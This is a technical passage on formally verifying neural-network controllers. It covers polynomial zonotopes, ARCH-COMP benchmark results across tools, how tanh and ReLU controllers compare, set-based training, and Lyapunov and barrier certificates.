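Tools therefore have to apply order reduction, as they do for ordinary zonotopes. The 2023 method of Ladner and Althoff shortens the expression before each layer so that the layer's output stays below a fixed number of terms. With their limit of a million, an expression may have about 1,000 terms before a quadratic layer but only about 16 before a layer of order 5. A higher order can loosen the final bounds when the reduction loses more precision than the better fit gains. In their experiments, some output sets eventually grew very large for this reason.

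The range of a curved set is also harder to find. For an ordinary zonotope, the verifier adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. The terms of a polynomial depend on one another, so finding its exact range is an optimisation problem. A quicker method treats every product of symbols as a new, unrelated symbol, but in the pendulum example this increases the excess width from 0.3 to 3 percent. A verifier needs such a range for the input of every neuron, so a poor estimate also leads to a poor fit.

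Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes*, give a more extreme example:

x = 2 + ε₁ε₂⁴ − ε₁ε₂².

The true range is [1.75, 2.25], because the two products nearly cancel. Treating them as unrelated gives [0, 4]. Since ε₂⁴ and ε₂² never differ by more than 0.25, the proposed remedy replaces ε₂⁴ with ε₂² and adds an error term of 0.25. The products then cancel completely, leaving x = 2 + 0.25β, which has the exact range.

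The same difficulty affects the final check of whether a set touches the unsafe region or lies inside the goal. The 2024 paper gives an example with a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits. A polynomial zonotope enclosed the outputs tightly enough for a proof, but the quick check returned "unknown" after 0.16 seconds. Splitting the output set into ever smaller pieces gave the proof after 23 seconds. With the simplified exponents, the whole analysis took 0.27 seconds and needed no splitting.

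## What happens on closed-loop benchmarks

The pendulum, docking, quadrotor and navigation problems in the earlier sections all come from ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition for closed-loop verifiers. Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools performed on its 12 benchmarks in 2026. All four ran on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. Some benchmarks have several instances, each with a different controller or scenario, and not every tool attempted every instance.

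| Tool | How it encloses the controller | How it encloses the plant | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | polynomial zonotopes | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | CROWN's linear bounds | Taylor models | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | CROWN's linear bounds | intervals or polytopes | 4 | 2 | 0 |

One of CORA's 14 proofs covers only part of the initial set. The immrax row follows the results table, which lists one benchmark as refuted although the accompanying text says immrax proved it.

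The problems are small, and no controller has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs or nine outputs. The organisers don't rank the tools, whose developers choose different settings for each benchmark. Running times also depend on how the tools are programmed. The benchmarks are the same as in the previous year's *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), and the verdicts have hardly changed, but JuliaReach's time on one instance fell from 232 to 66 seconds after its developers reworked the underlying software libraries.

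### TORA: a slow proof for ReLU and fast ones for smooth controllers

In the TORA benchmark, a spring connects a cart to a wall, and a controller steadies the cart by turning a weight inside it. JuliaReach proved the specification in 0.12 seconds for the controller labelled "tanh" and in 0.15 seconds for the sigmoid controller, without splitting the initial set. For the third controller, which uses ReLU, it had to split the set into 240 pieces and took 66 seconds.

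The three controllers have different tasks, however. The ReLU controller must keep the cart within limits for 20 seconds, while the other two must bring it into a goal region within 5 seconds. The ReLU instance also has a much larger initial set.

| Controller | Width of the initial set, per variable | Control steps | CORA (s) | CROWN-Reach (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
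| Sigmoid | 0.02 to 0.03 | 10 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| "Tanh" | 0.02 to 0.03 | 10 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 |

Each of JuliaReach's 240 pieces is between 0.02 and 0.033 wide in every variable, about the size of the whole initial set in the other two instances. A piece took 0.27 seconds on average, or 0.014 seconds per control step, compared with 0.015 for the sigmoid instance and 0.012 for the "tanh" instance. JuliaReach was therefore about equally fast on all three controllers for sets of similar size, and the 66 seconds are due to the larger initial set and the longer horizon. CROWN-Reach was fastest on the ReLU instance, which it split into 12 pieces.

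The "tanh" controller also probably has no tanh in its hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues write that both smooth controllers have sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output, but the figure captions for CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach label this one "ReLU/tanh". The captions are probably right, because *ReachNN* (2019), which introduced an early closed-loop verifier, has a benchmark with the same plant, initial set and goal, and one of its controllers combines ReLU and tanh. Manzanas Lopez et al. (2024) also call both controllers heterogeneous, meaning that each mixes activation functions, which is consistent with the captions. If the captions are right, the "tanh" controller has 60 ReLU neurons and one tanh neuron at the output, so its quick proof is weak evidence about tanh layers.

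The sigmoid controller is more informative because its hidden layers have 60 neurons with S-shaped activations. All four tools proved its specification, taking between 0.04 and 7.1 seconds.

### Docking: a wide initial set and a narrow margin

Docking is the only benchmark clearly described as having a controller with tanh hidden layers. Docking and CartPole are also the only benchmarks that no tool proved or refuted for the full initial set. On Docking, CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds. Its simulated runs looked stable, but its enclosure exploded over the 40 control steps. JuliaReach also returned "unknown", but in 7 seconds it found a proof for a smaller initial set, with each velocity between −0.14 and 0.14 instead of −0.28 and 0.28.

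Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. It limits the spacecraft's speed to

0.2 + 0.002054 × distance to the other spacecraft.

The nonlinearity is easy to handle for a box of states, since a tool only has to compare the highest speed in the box with the limit at the shortest distance. The small margin is a bigger problem. The spacecraft may start at (70, 70), about 99 metres away, with both velocities at 0.28 metres per second. Its speed is then 0.396 metres per second, less than 2 percent below the limit of 0.403.

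The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms, so an extra force of about 0.06 newtons in each direction, applied for one second, would use up that margin. An analysis that doesn't track which states produce which forces may combine the highest starting speed with a force that the controller applies only at lower speeds, and the check can then fail in the first second. With half the velocity range, the highest starting speed is 0.198, about half the limit, and much looser bounds suffice.

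But the margin can't explain why CORA's enclosure exploded, because the specification doesn't affect how the set evolves. The plant is linear, so the 512 tanh neurons are the most likely source of the growth. It is less clear whether they cause it at any width or only with such a large initial set. JuliaReach found its proof with the same neurons and the full range of positions, using DeepZ's tanh rule, the loosest of those discussed earlier for wide intervals. Tanh layers of this size therefore don't prevent a proof by themselves. However, halving the velocities both narrowed the pre-activation intervals and widened the margin, so the result doesn't show which change helped. A run with the full initial set and a higher speed limit would help separate the two effects.

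### Quadrotor: the same network with very different results

The quadrotor's controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. It must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, or 50 control steps, and keep it there. CORA proved that it does in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds, about 100 times as long. JuliaReach returned "unknown" for the full initial set, in which six variables range over ±0.4, and succeeded only when they ranged over ±0.004. Covering the full set would take a trillion (100⁶) boxes of that size.

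All three tools analysed the same network, so the activation function alone can't explain the differences in their results. CORA encloses the sigmoid neurons with curves and uses the same kind of set for the plant. JuliaReach encloses the neurons with straight lines and loses some dependencies when it converts Taylor models to zonotopes. The competition results don't show whether the neuron enclosure or the set conversion matters more.

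In the attitude-control benchmark, a sigmoid controller of the same size controls the orientation of a rigid body, but each variable's starting range is only 0.01 wide. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the specification in 3 to 7 seconds. JuliaReach could therefore handle initial sets about 0.01 wide on both problems. The plants differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the difficulty comes from the width of the initial set rather than from the sigmoid neurons.

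CORA is not the strongest tool on every benchmark. On one version of the double pendulum, it returned "unknown" after 6 seconds, while CROWN-Reach found a proof in 67 seconds with 225 pieces and JuliaReach found one in 825 seconds with 72 pieces.

### CartPole: 500 control steps

In the CartPole benchmark, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart and updates its action every 0.02 seconds. The specification applies from 8 to 10 seconds, so a verifier has to follow the loop through 500 control steps, compared with 20 for the single pendulum. During those two seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must stay within ±0.001. The position and angle start anywhere within ±0.1, so the enclosure has to shrink at least a hundredfold in those directions.

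CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only after reducing the initial set to 40 percent of its width in each of the four variables, which leaves about 2.6 percent of its volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown", and the other two tools have no result. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the enclosures looser. An excess of 1 percent per step would enlarge the enclosure by 22 percent after 20 steps and by a factor of about 145 after 500, unless the controller's damping offset it. The benchmark's description doesn't give the activation function, so this failure doesn't show whether tanh is a problem.

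### Studies that compare activation functions

A fairer test would keep the plant, initial set and goal the same and change only the controller's activation function. ReachNN's experiments come close, using six plants and four separately trained controllers for each: one with ReLU, one with sigmoid, one with tanh and one that mixes ReLU with another function.

ReachNN proved the goal for all six ReLU controllers, four sigmoid controllers, four mixed ones and two tanh controllers. This is some of the clearest evidence that tanh is harder, but it comes from one tool with an unusual method. ReachNN fits a single Bernstein polynomial to the whole network and bounds the error using samples and an upper limit on the network's steepness. For the TORA plant, it failed on both the sigmoid and the tanh controller, while Verisig, which turns networks into differential equations, proved both in about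 35 seconds each.

The experiments also show that a polynomial can fit a ReLU controller much more closely than a smooth one. On one plant's initial set, the polynomial's error, estimated by sampling, was around 10⁻¹² for the ReLU controller and around 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh controllers. The ReLU figure is no more than rounding error, so that controller was probably linear on the whole set, with no neuron switching between its two pieces. A smooth controller is never exactly linear. But the fit on the initial set doesn't explain why ReachNN verified the sigmoid controller and not the tanh one, since their errors were of the same order.

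Kochdumper and colleagues compare sigmoid and tanh controllers on six benchmarks, using Verisig, Verisig 2.0, ReachNN* (a later version of ReachNN) and their own polynomial zonotopes. The tools succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts with sigmoid and 16 of 24 with tanh. The plants are largely the same as in the ReachNN paper, and the controllers probably are too, so the two comparisons aren't independent. On two of the plants, each tool took almost the same time for both functions. For every tanh controller, at least one tool succeeded, so the failures reflect the limits of particular tools.

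A difference between sigmoid and tanh may also come from how steeply the trained networks react to their inputs. Steep networks are difficult for ReachNN even when they use ReLU. On a cart-pole problem, ReachNN's error bound for one steep ReLU controller became too large by the tenth step.

Which activation functions seem hard to verify also depends on the tool. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) introduces the verifier DeepNNC and compares it with ReachNN* on several types of controller. On the slowest benchmark, ReachNN* took 13,350 seconds for the sigmoid controller and 1,413 seconds for the one that combines ReLU and tanh, while DeepNNC took 3.6 seconds for each.

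The best comparison of tanh with ReLU comes from *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022). For each of seven control tasks, the researchers trained a smaller and a larger tanh network, along with ReLU networks of the same sizes, and ran POLAR on all 28. The smaller networks have two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the larger ones have three or four layers of 100. The table gives POLAR's times in seconds for five of the tasks.

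| Task | Smaller, tanh | Smaller, ReLU | Larger, tanh | Larger, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 17 | 3 | 125 | failed |
| B2 | 5 | 3 | failed | failed |
| B3 | 18 | 8 | 91 | 14 |
| TORA | 45 | 30 | failed | 53 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 84 | 26 | 677 | 58 |

Over all seven tasks, POLAR verified 12 of 14 tanh networks and 12 of 14 ReLU networks, though the tanh proofs took 1.5 to 12 times as long in these pairs. The larger TORA networks fit the claim that tanh makes verification fail, since POLAR verified the ReLU network but not the tanh one. Verisig 2.0 also failed on the tanh network, and its bound on the action had reached 10 million when it stopped. On B1, by contrast, POLAR failed on the larger ReLU network.

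These networks may be easier to verify than typical tanh controllers. The researchers started training from small weights because Verisig 2.0 would otherwise have produced looser enclosures. Small weights keep the pre-activation intervals narrow, and the tanh rules work well on narrow intervals. The two networks in each pair also learned different weights, so they differ in more than their activation functions.

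The paper's own tool, BBReach, requires a controller with an extra input layer that rounds each state to a grid cell. The action is then constant within each cell, so BBReach only has to run the network once per cell and doesn't need to enclose it. It proved all 28 specifications and took about as long for tanh as for ReLU.

Replacing the activation function in an existing controller avoids the problem of separately trained weights. *Rational Neural Network Controllers* (2023) does this for a pendulum controller, replacing tanh with a ratio of polynomials that behaves similarly. An analysis based on polynomial optimisation then gave very tight reachable sets and a significantly larger region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the pendulum returns to rest. Since the two functions are similar, the controller's real behaviour should have changed little, so most of the improvement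 probably comes from the new function suiting the analysis better.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) compares ReLU, sigmoid and tanh in networks that separate safe states from unsafe ones. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The three activation functions differed most during verification, but the researchers used their own method for ReLU and general-purpose solvers for the other two, so the differences could be due to the solvers. In a spacecraft example, their method proved the ReLU network correct within four hours. The tanh network violated the safety condition, so no verifier could have proved it safe.

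### A survey that tests single decisions

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares tools on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but only on ReLU networks and outside the control loop. A typical property is that small sensor errors never make the controller choose an unsafe action at a given moment. Tools that propagate bounds through the network handled large numbers of properties better than exact solvers, and α,β-CROWN was among the tools that scaled best.

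The survey also compares methods for finding all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method, PREMAP, found 91 percent of the unsafe region in 13 seconds without including any safe inputs.

Marzari and colleagues note that a controller can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors accumulate. Their open-loop tests include CartPole, but the closed-loop version, which runs for 500 control steps, is among the hardest problems in ARCH-COMP. They also write that verification over many steps lacks standard benchmarks. That is a little too strong, since ARCH-COMP has compared closed-loop tools eight times, but it has only 12 problems, and they are small.

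### Tracing a failure to its cause

Failures are harder to interpret than proofs because the competition's results are mainly a verdict and a running time for each instance. For docking, they don't include the widths of the pre-activation intervals or the size of the errors the tanh neurons added.

Tools could report how much of the final width comes from tanh, from the plant and from the initial set. A zonotope analysis gives each tanh neuron's error its own noise symbol, so it can add up these contributions as long as it hasn't merged symbols. The symbolic zonotopes described earlier already separate the initial set from approximation errors to decide where to split.

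Such a breakdown would still attribute to tanh errors that are large only because an earlier step widened the neuron's input interval. The first control step avoids most of this ambiguity because the pre-activation intervals in the first hidden layer depend only on the initial set and the weights. Measuring these intervals for the docking controller would show whether its neurons start in the range where the tanh rules return something close to a box.

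## Retraining the controller or proving an invariant instead

If a controller's pre-activation intervals are too wide for a proof, one remedy is a better enclosure of tanh. Another is to retrain the controller, aiming for weights that keep the intervals narrow. A third is to prove a property of a single step that guarantees safety for all time, instead of following the loop from step to step.

### Training on sets

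Ordinary training runs a network on individual inputs and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) instead trains on whole sets of inputs:

1. Surround a training input with a small set and propagate it through the network as a zonotope.
2. Compute a loss that grows with the size of the output zonotope as well as with the usual error.
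3. Differentiate the loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights in the direction that reduces it.

The third step is possible because a program can differentiate the formulas for the centre, the generators and the error radii. Every possible output in the zonotope has its own gradient, which points towards the centre, so each training step shrinks the zonotope.

Narrower intervals reduce the error for any activation function, but more so for tanh. Halving a short interval around zero divides DeepZ's error by about eight for tanh and by two for ReLU, although a ReLU's error disappears once its interval no longer contains zero.

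The penalty has less effect on intervals that are already very wide. On [−a, a], DeepZ's error radius grows with a at the rate

2a tanh a (1 − tanh² a),

which is 0.64 at a = 1 but only 0.06 at a = 3. A small change to the weights of a saturated neuron barely changes the error, so the gradient gives training little to work with. It therefore makes sense to start from small weights, as the researchers behind BBReach did.

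### How verifiability can cost control performance

The one-variable loop from earlier shows what a set penalty can do to a controller. Give the controller an adjustable weight w, so that

x′ = x − 0.5 tanh(wx),

and let x start in [−1, 1]. DeepZ's rule encloses the next state in an interval with half-width

1 + 0.5 tanh w − w(1 − tanh² w).

At w = 1 the half-width is 0.96, and its derivative with respect to w is 0.43. A gradient step of size 0.5 reduces w to 0.79 and the half-width to 0.88. If training continues, w settles at about 0.52, where the enclosure is smallest.

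| Weight w | Half-width of the actions | True half-width of the next state | DeepZ enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.34 |

The controller with w = 2 brings the states much closer to zero than the one with w = 0.52, but its enclosure is far looser. Training made the controller easier to verify partly by making it weaker. Penalizing only the size of the action set would be worse, because that penalty is smallest at w = 0, where the controller does nothing.

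The performance loss also depends on the enclosure rule. With tangent lines, the enclosure's half-width equals the true one for every weight in the table, so the same training would increase w instead of reducing it.

### The Navigation benchmark

The competition's Navigation benchmark compares two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output layer. The "standard" controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the "robust" one was trained on sets of states. The robot starts within 0.1 of the point (3, 3) in each coordinate and must reach a square around the origin after 30 control steps. An obstacle lies directly between the start and the goal.

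Sasaki and colleagues report these times for a proof:

| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the robust controller. CROWN-Reach needed about 26 times fewer pieces but was only six times faster, because it processes the pieces in parallel. As in its other benchmarks, immrax analysed a loop in which the controller responds continuously.

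The two networks have the same size and the same activation functions, so the difference must come from their weights. But the benchmark contains only one controller of each kind, and two ordinary training runs might produce controllers that differ in how hard they are to verify. Each network has 128 ReLU neurons and only two tanh neurons, so the result is only indirect evidence about tanh layers. Both controllers meet the specification, but the competition doesn't compare how quickly or smoothly they drive.

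### Training through the critic and through the plant

In reinforcement learning, no one supplies the correct action for each state. Many methods train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good an action is in a given state. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this training to sets. It encloses the uncertain state in a zonotope, propagates it through the actor to get a zonotope of actions, and stores both zonotopes for later training. The critic learns from a loss over its set of outputs. To improve the actor, the method propagates a set of gradients back through the critic to the actions, then through the actor.

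This kind of training controls the size of the action and critic sets, but the reachable set also depends on the plant. The verifier DiffReach, from *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, makes the entire closed-loop analysis differentiable. The controller learns to imitate an existing one, and its loss includes the additional term

λ log(1 + total width),

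where the total width adds up the widths of the reachable set over all state variables and time steps. The constant λ sets how much verifiability counts relative to tracking accuracy. The logarithm keeps a few very wide sets from dominating the training.

Early in training, the enclosures over many steps can be so large that the gradients become useless. DiffReach therefore starts with a single step and gradually lengthens the horizon. In tests on 1,000 random initial sets, the resulting models had much tighter reachable sets than ordinary ones, with "only slight degradation" in nominal performance. The tests cover a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, and they include both controllers and learned models of the plant.

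In the paper's planning experiments, ordinary and certified models succeeded about equally often under small disturbances. Under large disturbances, the certified models did much better when combined with a planner that penalises large reachable sets, so part of the advantage may come from the planner.

### Proving one step instead of many

Retraining tightens each enclosure, but errors still carry over from one step to the next in a long proof. A certificate avoids this by using a function of the state that changes in a known direction at every step, so checking one step from every relevant state is enough.

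A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where g(x) is the state one step after x and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it approaches zero and the state approaches the target.

Usually this inequality holds only in some region around the target. Li and colleagues therefore choose a box B and a level ρ, and check that every state x in B meets one of two conditions:

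- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) lies in B.

A state in B with V below ρ must meet the second condition, so its successor is also in B with V below ρ. The same argument applies at each later step, so the set of these states is invariant, meaning the system never leaves it. Requiring V to decrease everywhere in B would be simpler, but the check would often fail on states near the corners that don't matter for the proof.

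A barrier function h proves safety without requiring the system to settle anywhere. It is negative at every unsafe state, and the states with h ≥ 0 form the region that the system should never leave. For a plant in continuous time, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0,

with a positive constant α. Inside the region, h may decrease. At the edge, where h = 0, it can't decrease any further, so the state can't cross into the region where h is negative.

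### Why a loose bound does less harm

The loop x′ = x − 0.5 tanh x shows the advantage. When DeepZ's rule followed the initial set [−3, 3] for ten steps, the enclosure grew to ±7.94. Now take V(x) = x². One step reduces V by

tanh x · (x − 0.25 tanh x).

For x in an interval [l, u] with l > 0, plain interval arithmetic shows that the reduction is at least

tanh l · (l − 0.25 tanh u),

as long as the bracket is positive. This gives at least 0.0027 on [0.1, 0.3], 0.032 on [0.3, 1] and 0.57 on [1, 3]. By symmetry, the same bounds hold for negative states. Six intervals therefore prove that every state between 0.1 and 3 in absolute value moves closer to zero. A single DeepZ step on [−0.1, 0.1] shows that the states in that interval stay there.

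The proof uses the crudest bounds on tanh and still covers all future time. Each check starts from actual states rather than from an enclosure computed at an earlier step, so a loose bound on one interval can't loosen the bound on another. If a check fails, the verifier only has to split that interval. However, the bounds are too crude to predict well how quickly the state approaches zero. They guarantee that it is within 0.1 of zero after 73 steps, but it gets there in at most nine.

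The small interval around zero needs separate treatment because V and its reduction both vanish at the target, so even a tiny approximation error there can break the inequality. Li and colleagues either allow a small tolerance or leave out a neighbourhood of the target. With the neighbourhood left out, the continuous-time version proves that the state enters a small region and stays there, but not that it converges to the target.

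Certificates can also allow for disturbances. Suppose that in one step the controller removes at least a fraction κ of V and a disturbance adds at most v. When V is at the level ρ, the controller removes at least κρ, so V can't rise above ρ if v is at most κρ. Li and colleagues include this condition among those that α,β-CROWN can check.

### Bounding the derivative of tanh

In discrete time, a verifier needs bounds on the controller, the plant and the certificate. In continuous time, it also needs the gradient of the certificate, because the chain rule gives

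dh/dt = ∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)).

The gradient of h is easy to compute if h is a polynomial, but if h is a tanh network, the gradient contains the derivative 1 − tanh² at every neuron. This derivative peaks at 1 when the neuron's input is zero and falls towards 0 on both sides.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, enclose the bump between two parallel lines with the same slope as the chord. On [−1, 1], the bump is equally high at both ends, so the lines are horizontal, at 0.42 and 1. Splitting the interval at zero reduces the gap between the lines from 0.58 to 0.09, because the lines on each half can slope with the bump.

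The gradient of the whole network is a product of such terms and weight matrices, one pair for each layer. To multiply two uncertain quantities p and q with lower bounds p₀ and q₀, the method uses the fact that (p − p₀)(q − q₀) is never negative. Rearranging gives a linear lower bound on the product:

pq ≥ q₀p + p₀q − p₀q₀.

Similar inequalities give the other bounds, and together they form the McCormick relaxation. α,β-CROWN bounds gradients in a related way, by adding the steps of the gradient calculation to the function it analyses.

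The paper's printed rule for tanh is unsound on some lopsided intervals. On [−0.5, 3], the lower bounding line is the tangent at the left end, which reaches 2.29 at the right end, where tanh is just under 1. Using the smaller of the two end slopes for both bounding lines, as DeepZ does, would fix this. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, but if the program contains it too, the proofs that follow need to be repeated.

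### Results for tanh certificates

Vertovec and colleagues verified six barrier functions for systems with two to four state variables. They used tanh networks for all six because tanh consistently gave the largest invariant sets. Their method divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits a piece along its longest edge if the bounds on it are inconclusive. They compared it with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear conditions.

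| Hidden layers of the barrier function | Time (s) | Pieces examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 | 25,446 | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 | 9,142 | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 | 4,608 | no result |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 | 3,026,098 | no result |

The network with 512 tanh neurons is as large as the docking controller, and its proof took less than two and a half minutes on an old consumer graphics card. But this network is the certificate, not the controller. For the two systems with control inputs, the proof shows that some allowed action keeps the system safe, but not that a particular neural controller chooses it. A safety filter could use this result to override actions that violate the barrier condition. Verifying a fixed controller requires putting its own action into the inequality, which adds the controller's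 approximation errors to those of the certificate.

α,β-CROWN can check such combined conditions by branch and bound on boxes of states. To decide where to split a box, it multiplies the width of each state variable by its coefficient in the linear bound, and cuts the variable with the largest product.

### Finding a certificate

Someone has to find the certificate before a verifier can check it. A common method alternates between training and searching for states that violate the condition, and adds those states to the training data. Li and colleagues note that this method often needs carefully chosen starting weights and can produce networks that are hard to verify.

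They therefore also train the controller and certificate on the verifier's own bounds. The training data consists of boxes that cover the state space, and the loss for each box is the amount by which the guaranteed lower bound falls short of zero. When training makes no progress on a box, they split it and return the pieces to the data. For a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) likewise trains barrier functions on zonotopes, because a loss computed at finitely many points can't guarantee anything about the states in between.

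In *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) instead use an optimisation solver to search for the certificate. The solver looks for polynomials that it can write as sums of squares, which are never negative. Tanh doesn't fit this framework exactly, so they replace it with a similar function that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe without error. The proof covers a controller built with the replacement function. To verify an existing tanh controller, the method would have to enclose tanh between polynomial bounds, which brings back the approximation error.

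They also give an example of what can go wrong when a certificate is valid only locally. The system x′ = 2x is unstable, since every step doubles the distance from zero. Yet the function

V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5

decreases at every step that starts between −0.5 and 0.5. It decreases because it has a peak at zero, and the state is rolling away from it. The proof therefore needs a second step, which looks for a level such that all states with V below it lie inside the checked region and include the target. Here no such level exists, because V is lowest at −2 and 2, outside the region.

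Even with a valid certificate, this second step can shrink the region a lot. If the largest suitable level set doesn't contain the whole initial set, the part outside it remains unproved, although the controller may be safe there. A failed search is also inconclusive, since another certificate might work. According to Detailleur and colleagues, deciding whether a closed loop is stable is NP-hard in general, even if the network has a single neuron.

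A certificate also has to hold throughout a region of the state space, whereas a reachability tool only follows the states the system visits from its initial set. The number of boxes needed to cover such a region grows quickly with the number of state variables, as does the number of simulations in a grid. Adaptive splitting avoids many of these boxes, but one barrier function in the table still required three million pieces.

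Certificates also don't suit some specifications. The pendulum has to be in its safe range after half a second, but a barrier function doesn't show that the state reaches a given range by a given time. A Lyapunov function does bound the time through κ, but the bound can be as loose as the 73 steps in the example. The continuous-time conditions also assume that the action changes continuously with the state. A digital controller holds each action until the next sample, so a proof must also cover how far the state can move before then.
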